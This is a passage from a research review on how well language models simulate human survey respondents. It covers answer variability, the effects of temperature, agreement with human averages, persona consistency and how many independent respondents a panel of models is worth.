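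How much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated seems to depend heavily on which company built the model. Costa and colleagues compared 15 models at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that makes every model's answers more uniform. The average standard deviation between repeated answers was about 0.01 points on the six-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.30 points for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. Model family accounted for 96 percent of the differences in stability, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researchers take this as evidence that post-training determines how stable the answers are. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because families also differ in their training text and design.

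In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each of 1,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and asked it 15 attitude questions three times per person. Two answers to the same question about the same person were identical 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between runs was only 12 percent of the variance among people that the 31 facts left unexplained, ranging from 4.5 percent for life satisfaction to 31.5 percent for loyalty to leaders. Repeating the prompt therefore didn't reproduce the variety among people who fit the same description.

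### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature is an obvious way to get more varied answers, but it had little effect in two studies. In the study of "even" and "only", the researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, with 20 runs at each setting, and the answers hardly changed. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports a small shift when a model had to name the best album. The leading answer's share fell from 90 percent at a temperature of 0.8 to 82 percent at 2.0, but the model named only the same two albums throughout.

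The temperature formula explains why. Suppose a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 equally among the ratings 1 to 4. The table shows how these probabilities change at higher temperatures if the researcher counts only these five answers.

| Temperature | Share of 5 | Share of each other rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.025% | 5.00 |
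| 2 | 94% | 1.5% | 4.85 |
| 5 | 57% | 11% | 3.92 |
| 10 | 36% | 16% | 3.41 |

At a temperature of 2, the answers are still nearly unanimous. At a temperature of 5 they vary widely, but as many runs answer 1 as answer 4, whereas real people who lean toward an answer of 5 would choose 4 far more often than 1. The model's probabilities don't contain that pattern, so no temperature can produce it. The average also drifts toward the middle of the scale. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns that this drift can make the simulated answers less accurate.

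Temperature also can't change the ranking of the options by probability. If 18 percent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the model's probability of yes is 0.999, raising the temperature moves its share of yes answers down toward 50 percent but never below it. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes, the distribution approaches uniform at very high temperatures, with every option equally likely whatever people think.

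In practice, the text becomes incoherent long before that limit, because the temperature applies to every token the model could write. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.999 and "no" 0.001, and the researcher wants a 60/40 split. The odds must fall from 999 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which requires a temperature of ln 999 / ln 1.5, or about 17. Suppose also that the vocabulary contains another 100,000 tokens, each with a probability of one in 100 billion. At a temperature of 1, one of them would appear about once in a million runs. At 17, only about one run in 13,500 would produce a yes or a no, and the rest would produce one of the other tokens.

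When Kamath and colleagues raised the temperature, the models' ratings became more varied, but many replies turned into endless strings of random tokens before the variation reached the human level. Replies that include written reasoning are especially prone to this because a single stray token can disrupt everything after it. Reading the probabilities of the permitted answers avoids the stray tokens, but the ratings 1 and 4 in the table remain equally likely.

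### What the spread alone cannot show

The single-person reading predicts nearly identical answers if the person has firm views. But these studies mostly compared the model with people who answered each question once, so they don't show how much one person's answers would vary. A real person might well rate a likelihood at 70 the first time and 75 the second, so a model that returns the same number 30 times could be more consistent than any individual.

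A wide spread of answers is also ambiguous, as GPT-3.5's requests in the money game show. Even if the answers to one question exactly matched the human distribution, they could come from a single undecided respondent.

Most importantly, a narrow spread doesn't show whose answer the model is giving. Wu and colleagues describe a task in which participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the rule that produced them was likely to produce 41. Only two of 11 people said yes, but every run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes because all the numbers were odd. People also seem to have considered that 41 is outside the teens and thirties. In another task, participants saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97 percent correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs, and Claude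 Opus did in nine.

Wu and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreement was extreme, so the cases don't indicate how common such answers are. Still, in both tasks the models were as consistent as one person with firm views, and they gave an answer that few or almost no participants gave.

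## Agreement with the average person, and knowledge of the spread

A model that gives the same answer in every run may still be giving the average person's answer. To measure how close it comes, researchers correlate its answers with human averages over many items. This correlation needs a benchmark because individual people's answers also correlate with the average, to a degree that depends on how much people agree with one another.

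### How well one person predicts the average

Suppose many people rate the same list of words, and a researcher rescales each person's ratings to have a variance of 1. Person j's rating of word i is then

xᵢⱼ = mᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where mᵢ is the population's average rating of the word and eᵢⱼ is person j's departure from it. If different people's departures are unrelated, any two people's ratings have only m in common. The correlation r between them therefore equals the variance of m, and the departures account for the remaining 1 − r.

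The covariance between one person's ratings and the population average is also r. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 1 and √r, gives a correlation of √r. When a researcher averages k people, their departures partly cancel out and the variance of the mean falls to r + (1 − r)/k. The mean of k people then correlates with the population average at

r / √(r × [r + (1 − r)/k]) = √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

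If two people's answers correlate at 0.25, one person's answers correlate with the population average at 0.50, the mean of four people's answers at 0.76, and the mean of ten people's answers at 0.88.

The same calculation applies to predicting individuals. In this example, a respondent who gave each item its average rating would correlate with a randomly chosen person at √r, or 0.50, while two ordinary people would correlate at only 0.25. A model can therefore predict people better than they predict each other just because its ratings are less idiosyncratic.

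### Word ratings and the "number needed to beat"

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) measured how many people it takes to outperform GPT-4 at rating English words, using published ratings as the standard. The four tasks involved rating how concrete a word is, how positive it is, how closely related two uses of it are ("marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"), and how iconic it is, meaning how much it sounds like what it means. GPT-4 rated each item at a temperature of 0, and Trott recruited new participants to rate the same items.

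He then drew random groups of one, two, three or more participants, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the averages with the published ones. The number needed to beat is the smallest group size at which the human averages did significantly better than GPT-4. The last column of the table shows the group size that the formula above predicts from the first two columns.

| Task | Average person's correlation with published ratings | GPT-4's correlation | Number needed to beat | Predicted by the formula |
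|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 5 or 8, depending on the test | 4 |
| Positivity | 0.55 | 0.75 | 11 | 3 |

The formula works for the first two tasks but not for positivity. It assumes that all participants are equally good raters, but their correlations with the published positivity ratings varied widely. Participants were also unevenly spread over the word lists, which Trott says is why larger groups did not always do better. The figure of 11 may therefore overstate the size of the crowd GPT-4 can match.

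These figures use rank correlations, and the results differ with ordinary (Pearson) correlations. By that measure, GPT-4 was no better than the average individual on relatedness, but no group of any size beat it on positivity.

GPT-4's training data may have included some of the published ratings, but probably not those for iconicity, which appeared in 2023, after the training data ended in September 2021. Trott also added GPT-4 to human groups as one more participant. For concreteness, this improved the average ratings of groups smaller than six. He concludes that GPT-4's ratings reflect more than one person's judgment, but not a particularly large crowd's.

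### Similarity judgments

In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026), models rated the similarity of pairs of objects, such as a cow and a goat. The human data came from an older study in which eight people rated all 2,211 pairs of 67 objects. Each model completed the task 24 times, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

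GPT-4o's averages correlated with the human averages at 0.74 when each run had a different surname, and at 0.76 without surnames. GPT-5-mini did slightly better, at 0.78. The median correlation between pairs of individual people was only 0.50.

The models' figures are correlations with a group average, while 0.50 is a correlation between two individuals, so comparing them directly makes the models look further ahead of an individual than they are. If two people correlate at 0.50, a ninth person should correlate with the average of the other eight at about 0.67, and the average of two new people should reach about 0.77. By this estimate, GPT-4o matches the group about as well as one new person or the average of two would. A respondent who always gave the true population average would reach about 0.94. All these estimates are rough because there were only eight human raters.

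Part of the shortfall is systematic, so averaging over more runs would not remove it. People rated body parts such as eyes, ears and fingers as similar to most animals, and the models mostly did not. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for pairs from the same category but only 0.63 for pairs from different categories.

### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a recent model can predict people better than other people do. The researchers wrote short biographies of fictional people, varying details such as income and age at death. Participants read two biographies at a time and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same task and told it to answer as an adult American. They collected its answers before publishing any of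 the human results, so the model could not have learned those results from the literature.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time and disagreed 39 percent. The correlation between their choices was 0.22, the first share minus the second. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and at 0.36 when it reasoned first.

Abdel Haq and colleagues then estimated how much of this advantage came from the model choosing less randomly than people do. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, their two choices correlated at 0.49. If people choose at random a fraction ν of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference, that correlation equals (1 − ν)², so ν is about 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.09 for GPT-5.4 when it answered immediately.

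People also have different preferences. Noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because one person's repeated choices correlated at 0.49 and two people's choices at only 0.22. The researchers estimate that, on average, 20 percent of people truly prefer the less popular of the two lives.

A model that always chose the more popular life, except for noise equal to GPT-5.4's, would correlate with individuals at about 0.38. GPT-5.4's actual correlation was 0.33, which implies that it identified the majority's preference for 86 percent of the pairs. The estimate rises to 92 percent when it reasoned first. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be 100 percent or below 70 percent. They also rely on the simplifying assumption that the model either identifies the majority's preference or chooses at random.

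Other results are less like a typical American's. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, it would give up more than twice as much income for a longer life as people would. When it answered immediately, the gap was 44 percent, which could be due to chance. People slightly favored whichever story came first, but without reasoning GPT-5.4 favored the second, with a bias about five times as strong.

In a further test, the researchers told GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk and long life. This changed many of its choices but hardly improved its predictions. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 without reasoning and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. GPT-5.4's success therefore seems to come from predicting what Americans in general prefer.

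### Why matching the average fits both readings

Ogg and colleagues averaged many runs before comparing them with people. This method would give a high correlation whether the runs resembled one typical person or a varied group, because the two can have the same average.

Setting the temperature to 0, as Trott did, doesn't solve this problem. Even a model whose probabilities matched a population perfectly would then always give the population's most common answer, which is often near the average, so it would look like one typical person.

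The benefit of averaging can distinguish the two readings. In the study of life stories, one person's choice correlated with another's at 0.22. By the formula, the average choice of a very large number of people would correlate with an individual's at √0.22, or 0.47. GPT-5.4's repeated answers without reasoning correlated with each other at 0.83, so averaging infinitely many runs would raise its correlation with individuals only from 0.33 to 0.33/√0.83, or 0.36. Its runs therefore behave much more like repeated answers from one fairly decided respondent than like answers from different people.

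The similarity judgments show the same pattern. Agreement among raters, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings, was 0.49 for people and 0.95 for GPT-5-mini's simulated participants. Across models, Ogg and colleagues found that those closest to the human average also tended to have the most uniform runs. No model both matched the average closely and varied as much as people did. Some, such as Gemma-7b, varied between runs about as much as people differed from each other, but they matched the average less well.

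### Scoring a model as a person and as a population

Nguyen and colleagues applied both readings to the same answers. They used 4,407 statements, from "A ball is round" to political claims and aphorisms. They recruited 2,046 Americans online and showed each of them 50 statements, asking whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement received about 23 ratings. The researchers then put both questions to 35 post-trained models, most of them released between 2022 and 2024, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

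In the first analysis, each model counted as one respondent, with its more probable answer taken as its response. A respondent's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the human majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The square root of the product of these two scores measures the respondent's common sense.

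A perfectly typical person would side with the majority on nearly every statement and score close to 100 percent. The median participant scored 79 percent and the average model 72 percent. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82 percent, higher than 64.5 percent of the participants, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored higher than only about a third of participants. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 percentage points.

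The participants had a small advantage because their own votes helped determine the majority, but a calculation that accounted for this gave similar results. Most of these models were therefore less typical than an ordinary person, which counts against the idea that a post-trained model automatically gives the majority's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues then treated each model's probabilities as the shares of a simulated population that would answer yes. This time they scored the statements instead of the respondents. A statement's consensus score runs from 0, when opinion is evenly split, to 1, when it is unanimous. Its awareness score is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view.

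For example, 86 percent of people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 95 percent expected most others to agree. The statement's combined score was 83 percent. In the population simulated by GPT-3.5, 95 percent agreed but 40 percent expected most others to, which gave a score of 60 percent. GPT-3.5 reproduced the majority opinion, but most of its simulated people failed to predict that the others shared it.

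Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60. That is a demanding comparison for the models, but by the formula, a perfect predictor would correlate with the full sample at about 0.87, so comparing the models with 0.60 understates how far they are from the best possible result.

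A statement's score here depends largely on how divided people are about it, and a model can identify the majority's view without reproducing the size of the majority. GPT-4o could therefore agree with the average more closely than most people did in similarity judgments and still have a correlation of 0.13 here. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which made nearly every statement look unanimous.

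Some errors were also systematic. People agreed more about literal statements than about figures of speech, but the population simulated by Gemini Pro 1.0 showed the opposite pattern. The scores of all 35 models combined explained 36 percent of the variation in the human scores, compared with at most 17 percent for a single model, so the models' errors were not all the same.

Asking models what most other people think revealed little extra knowledge in this study. On average, a model's own answer differed from its prediction of most people's answer for only about 10 percent of the statements, mainly aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

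### Asking for the percentages

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared asking a model for the percentages with two ways of sampling its answers: reading the probabilities of the answer options, and having the model write 30 answers in a row, as if from 30 members of a group. The questions covered American opinions, opinions in other countries, and how likely people were to read particular books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included that group's answers to five similar questions.

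The measure of error was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match. If people split 60/40 and a model always gives the majority answer, the error is 0.40.

| Source of the distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.23 |
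| GPT-4 writes 30 answers in a row | 0.28 |
| Every option gets an equal share | 0.36 |
| GPT-4's answer probabilities | 0.55 |
| Everyone gives the group's most common answer | 0.71 |

The last row shows the result that a perfectly typical member of the group would produce. GPT-4's answer probabilities were worse than assuming an even split, but its stated percentages were considerably better. Adjusting the temperature reduced the error of GPT-4's probabilities to 0.27, so much of that error came from overconfidence. The same adjustment reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.50 to 0.47.

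*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found a similar gap with GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Pooling the answers of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46, while asking the model once for the percentages gave 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

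Both studies also included simpler tests in which the prompt gave the distribution. When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs, yet it correctly described the split as 70/30. The model failed to follow the instruction, but its correct description only repeats numbers from the prompt, so the survey questions are better evidence that models have learned how opinion is distributed.

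Stated percentages are not always more accurate than sampled answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution. Models built to predict human behavior tended to do better when researchers sampled their answers. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for sampled answers and last for stated ones. Training can also narrow the gap. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained models to match human response distributions and found that the improvement carried over to new questions in the same domain, though the models could lose other abilities, such as creativity.

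### Turning stated percentages back into answers

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, proposes a method of the same name that uses a model's stated probabilities to get more varied output. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A separate program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities, so the model doesn't have to make the random choice itself.

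On the 100 survey questions, verbalized sampling and a plain request for percentages were about equally accurate. Evidence from other uses is less relevant to surveys. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that tests of verbalized sampling mainly measured either variety or how well it reproduced distributions the model had already learned. Even for variety, asking for many answers at once may be enough, without asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 answers, and 87 percent when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 percent.

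A model can estimate percentages accurately without simulating a group of individuals, just as a well-informed person can estimate how others would vote. When Meister and colleagues gave crowd workers the task on two of the three sets of questions, the workers' error was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. They consider human performance a weak standard because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the opposing political party. The models' training data may also have included published results of the surveys. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided that problem with their unpublished study, but they asked GPT-5.4 for its own choices rather than for percentages.

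The percentages a model states for each question also don't show how any one person would answer several questions. A program that uses them to draw each simulated person's answers one question at a time loses the correlations between questions, as does asking a model each question separately. A researcher could ask for the percentage of people giving each combination of answers, but 20 yes/no questions have more than a million combinations.

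## Variation within and between simulated people

Researchers test whether a model can answer as distinct people by simulating a population of individuals and questioning each one more than once.

### Two answers from each simulated person

Murthy and colleagues adapted the experiment in which people twice chose a color for each word. They asked language models to give a color, as a six-digit hex code, for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They simulated 150 people with each model and collected two answers per word from each simulated person.

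Each simulated person in this study is a prompt, and both of that person's answers come from it. Some prompts described a person, while others opened with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or with its words scrambled. Another set contained only the question, and the researchers ran it at several temperatures up to 2. At any given temperature, all 150 people in that set had the same answer probabilities, so apart from chance, their answers had to vary as much within a person as between people.

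Internal variability is the distance between one person's two choices, on a scale that roughly matches how different the colors look. Population variability is the average distance between different people's choices. Murthy and colleagues plotted each word as a point, with population variability on the horizontal axis and internal variability on the vertical. The table shows where a word would fall if half of all choices were red, half were blue, and the two colors were 100 units apart. The last row shows a population that always chooses red.

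| Population | Internal variability | Population variability | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous: everyone picks red or blue at random each time | 50 | 50 | On the diagonal |
| Heterogeneous: half always pick red, half always pick blue | 0 | 50 | Below the diagonal |
| Everyone always picks red | 0 | 0 | On the diagonal, at the corner |

Real people mostly differed more from each other than from themselves. For the models, variation within and between simulated people was about equal under every type of prompt and at every temperature. Equal variation fits a single respondent, whether decided or undecided, but not a group of people with differing associations.

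Murthy and colleagues also calculated a score for each word:

d = average over people of |internal − population| / √2

Dividing by √2 gives the distance from the diagonal. People averaged 15.82, and no model had an average close to that. The score needs some caution because the formula takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging. In the first row of the table, each person's two choices differ by either 0 or 100 units, and both differences are 50 away from the population figure, so that wavering population would get the same score as the divided one. Plotting the averages for each word avoids this problem, so the plots are better evidence.

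Prompts raised the score more than temperature did, but prompts with unrelated or scrambled sentences raised it more than descriptions of people did. The differences between simulated people therefore had little to do with who they were supposed to be. To explain this, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) suggest in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* that random material in a prompt may make a model less certain about everything, whereas the differences between real people are probably specific to a task.

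The study also compared five pairs of models, each with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been aligned, which here means trained further on human or AI feedback. Two of the unaligned models gave too many invalid color codes to analyze, which left three complete pairs. The aligned models scored about the same as their partners or lower, except in one pair, where the aligned model scored higher at some temperatures.

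### Disagreement that does not form groups

In the second task, Murthy and colleagues asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They used the names of ten animals and ten American politicians. For each name, the other nine in its category form 36 pairs, so a respondent's 36 answers describe that person's concept of the animal or politician.

A clustering method that did not fix the number of groups in advance then estimated whether the respondents shared one concept or fell into groups with different concepts. If people share a concept and differ only through occasional slips, one group is enough to describe them. Among real people, the probability of more than one concept averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most models it was very low, and only a few unaligned models reached the human level. Alignment lowered the probability by about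 0.08 on average. Most models also did not show more variety for politicians than for animals.

Two real people chosen at random agreed about half the time, and two simulated people agreed equally often or less. But the simulated people's disagreements didn't divide them into groups with different concepts. One undecided respondent answering repeatedly would produce the same pattern, and a researcher who measured only the amount of disagreement would have mistaken it for human diversity.

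These were small models, and larger ones might do better. The tasks were also simple, and all the questions were in English.

### How stable real people are

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) provides a human benchmark from 2,058 people who answered the same questions on two occasions. The table divides the variance that remains after subtracting each question's average answer.

| Source of variation | Share |
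|---|---|
| A person's lasting opinion on a particular question | 55% |
| A person's general tendency to give high or low answers | 6% |
| A general shift in a person's answers on one occasion | 1% |
| Changes on single questions that did not last | 38% |

The first two rows are stable differences between people and add up to about 61 percent. The rest is variation within people. This stable share is a measure of reliability:

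reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same 1,000 personas three times and found an average reliability of 0.825. This suggests that the simulated people were more consistent than real people, though the comparison is rough because the sets of questions were different.

That consistency came from the persona prompts, because nothing else carries over from one run to the next. Suchecki and Florès used a regression to estimate how much of the variance in answers the 31 facts in each persona could explain. With the variance of the human answers set to 1, the unexplained variance for the model was 0.147, and variation between runs accounts for about 0.098 of this. Stable differences that the regression didn't capture could account for at most the remaining 0.05, which may just reflect combinations of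 facts that the regression missed.

Reliability can also be low when a model usually repeats its answers. When asked how interested a person was in politics, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 92 percent of the time, but this question had the lowest reliability of the 15, at 0.645. The model chose "quite interested" for 89 percent of the personas, so its answers differed little from one to another.

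### Adding differences that last

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested common ways to make simulated people more varied, including a higher temperature, an instruction to be diverse, and a longer life story. They used a survey in which Americans answered 14 political questions, and most answered them again ten days later. With these methods, reliability on the open model Qwen was only 33 to 59 percent of the human level.

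Real people moved from one side of the scale to the other on 8.1 percent of the repeated questions, while the simulated people did so on 15 to 18 percent. A researcher who surveyed the simulated panel twice would conclude that opinion was changing about twice as fast as it really was.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person extra traits that stayed the same across questions: a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and issues on which the person disagreed with their party. They then sharpened each person's answer probabilities with the equivalent of a temperature of 0.15, and adjusted the totals to match published survey percentages. On Qwen, these simulated people switched sides on 7.4 percent of questions, close to the human rate. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead of political traits didn't reproduce the improvement in how answers to different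 questions were related, so longer prompts alone can't explain it.

Under the same settings, people simulated with Google's Gemma were far too stable, switching sides on only 0.4 percent of questions. A random draw assigns the traits, and the model predicts how someone with those traits would answer, so the method doesn't show that Qwen contains distinct people whom the right prompt can bring out.

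### A population made from one network

In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) changed the network instead of the prompt. Their program switches off about a tenth of a network's neurons at random. Each pattern of switched-off neurons defines one member of the population, regardless of the prompt, and the program saves the pattern so that the same member can answer again.

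Roberts and colleagues made populations of 50 from each of nine small language models and repeated two earlier experiments. One tested whether models link an item more strongly to its category when people consider it a typical member. The populations showed this effect, but more weakly than the intact networks did. The other tested structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. In several models, a preceding sentence with the same structure made the next sentence more probable, but one with the same meaning and a different structure had 93 to 98 percent as much effect. The researchers conclude that experiments on a single network tend to overstate its human-like behavior.

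They don't claim that their populations approximate a group of humans. In the experiment on typical items, three of the nine populations did not differ significantly from the original network. All 50 members learned from the same text and differ only in which neurons are missing. Their disagreement is useful for finding results that depend on a few neurons, but people disagree for other reasons, such as different experiences. Switching neurons off at random is also an established way to estimate how uncertain a network is, which is consistent with the argument by Abdurahman and colleagues that a model's variation reflects one respondent's confidence.

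### A different model for each participant

Separately developed models might differ more than copies of one network. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tested this with a word-fluency task in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* They used recordings of 106 people who each had one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they could. They then ran 34 models in 45 configurations, some with different amounts of reasoning. Each configuration did the task once for every participant, with a prompt that included the person's age, education and number of correct words.

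Of the 45 configurations, 21 stayed close enough to the requested word count for a direct comparison. Each produced about 1,790 words in total, as the people did.

| Participants | Different words | Words given by only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (most varied configuration) | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning (least varied) | 62 | 8 |

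Each word came up about four times among the people and 29 times among Grok's simulated participants, on average.

Participants did the task only once, so these totals don't separate variation within people from variation between them. But the researchers could compare which words tended to appear on the same person's list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model, didn't combine words the way individual people do. For the 197 words that both it and people produced, its word associations correlated with people's at only 0.22.

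Qiu and colleagues then built 1,000 mixed panels, taking each participant's list from a configuration chosen at random from the up to 33 available for that participant. The panels produced 179 different words on average, more than 19 of the 21 single configurations but only 38 percent of the human total. The most varied panel produced 214, still fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

Mixing failed because the models used largely the same words. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of the smaller vocabulary that also appeared in the larger one. The average was 74 percent across all pairs and 90 percent among Anthropic's models. This measure can exaggerate how alike two models are, since a model that uses only 62 common words will share most of them with almost any other. But the mixed panels' low totals don't depend on this measure.

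### Whether each model is one individual

If separate models are individuals, each should have its own lasting opinions. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for these by having ten open models rate words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. The full list had more than 100,000 words, and each model rated every word five times on each scale. They divided each rating into parts:

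yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here y is the rating that model j gives word i on run k, and μ is the overall average. The term τ is the effect of the word that all models share. A model's response bias, β, is its tendency to give high or low ratings to every word. Idiosyncrasy, ι, is a model's consistent deviation on a particular word, beyond the shared effect and its general bias. The last term, ε, is the variation between runs.

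Judgments shared across models accounted for 32 percent of the variance, and each model's idiosyncrasies accounted for 17 percent on average. The idiosyncratic share ranged from 5 percent for how positive a word is to 34 percent for its association with men or women. Response bias and variation between runs made up the rest. A model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. This is good evidence that each model behaves like a distinct respondent, and that running it again is like retesting that respondent.

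Some of the idiosyncrasy may still come from how models use a scale, because the equation treats bias as a constant shift in a model's ratings. Suppose the average ratings of two words are 2 and 4, and one model rates them 1 and 5. Its mean rating is 3, the same as the overall mean, so it shows no bias, and its preference for extreme numbers is counted as an idiosyncratic opinion about each word.

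The models also seem less individual than people. Once shared judgment is subtracted, idiosyncrasy accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variance in the models' word ratings, whereas in *Item-Mean Surrogates* lasting opinions on particular questions account for 55 percent of it in people's survey answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found much less individuality in personality. They gave 56 models a questionnaire that 20,993 people had completed. It includes statements such as "I worry about things" and opposite ones such as "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first kind usually disagree with the second, but a respondent who favors high numbers on the answer scale will tend to agree with both.

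Across respondents, the covariance between the average answers to the two kinds of statement equals the variance of response bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in personality than in response bias. For the five traits in the questionnaire, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people.

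The two results are compatible, because a model can have lasting opinions about particular words without having a personality that a questionnaire made for humans can measure. A persona prompt can also override most of what distinguishes one model from another. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, in 50 runs each. The assigned persona explained 92 percent of the variance in their self-reports, and the choice of model explained 0.3 percent. The personas were deliberately far apart, which increases the share of variance they explain.

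### How many people a panel of models is worth

If each model is one respondent, asking ten models a question 100 times gives ten respondents rather than 1,000. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated runs as independent participants makes results look more precise than they are. The ten models are not independent of each other either. If the errors of k models correlate at ρ on average, the panel is worth

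n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. This is the same reasoning that determines how much averaging several people's ratings helps. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly found that 21 model configurations judging labels for online products were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34).

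These figures measure errors against a single correct answer, and people make shared mistakes too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared models with people more directly. They used sentence pairs that many people had labeled, often differently, and measured how closely the answers of 32 models matched the distribution of people's labels. The 32 models together did as well as 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 randomly chosen people would, depending on the set of sentences. The researchers estimated that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this number above 4.0.

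A panel can reach even these small numbers when all its models give the same answer. If people split 80/20 on a question, the squared error between the split among m randomly chosen people and the actual split averages 0.32/m. A panel in which every model gives the majority answer has an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, the same as the average for four people. Thirty-two copies of one typical person would count as four people on this question, and as 1.5 on a question with a 60/40 split.

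Averaging many runs and averaging many models remove different kinds of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question, its separate runs were almost unrelated, so averaging more runs reduces the random error. But the average errors of different models had correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure. The models were wrong about the same questions in the same direction, and adding models doesn't remove this shared error. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others in this study.

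The similarity between models is harder to measure in creative writing. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared many models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's. An influential study of the "Artificial Hivemind" reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. Of 750 responses, 81 percent compared time to a river, but the others used many different images.

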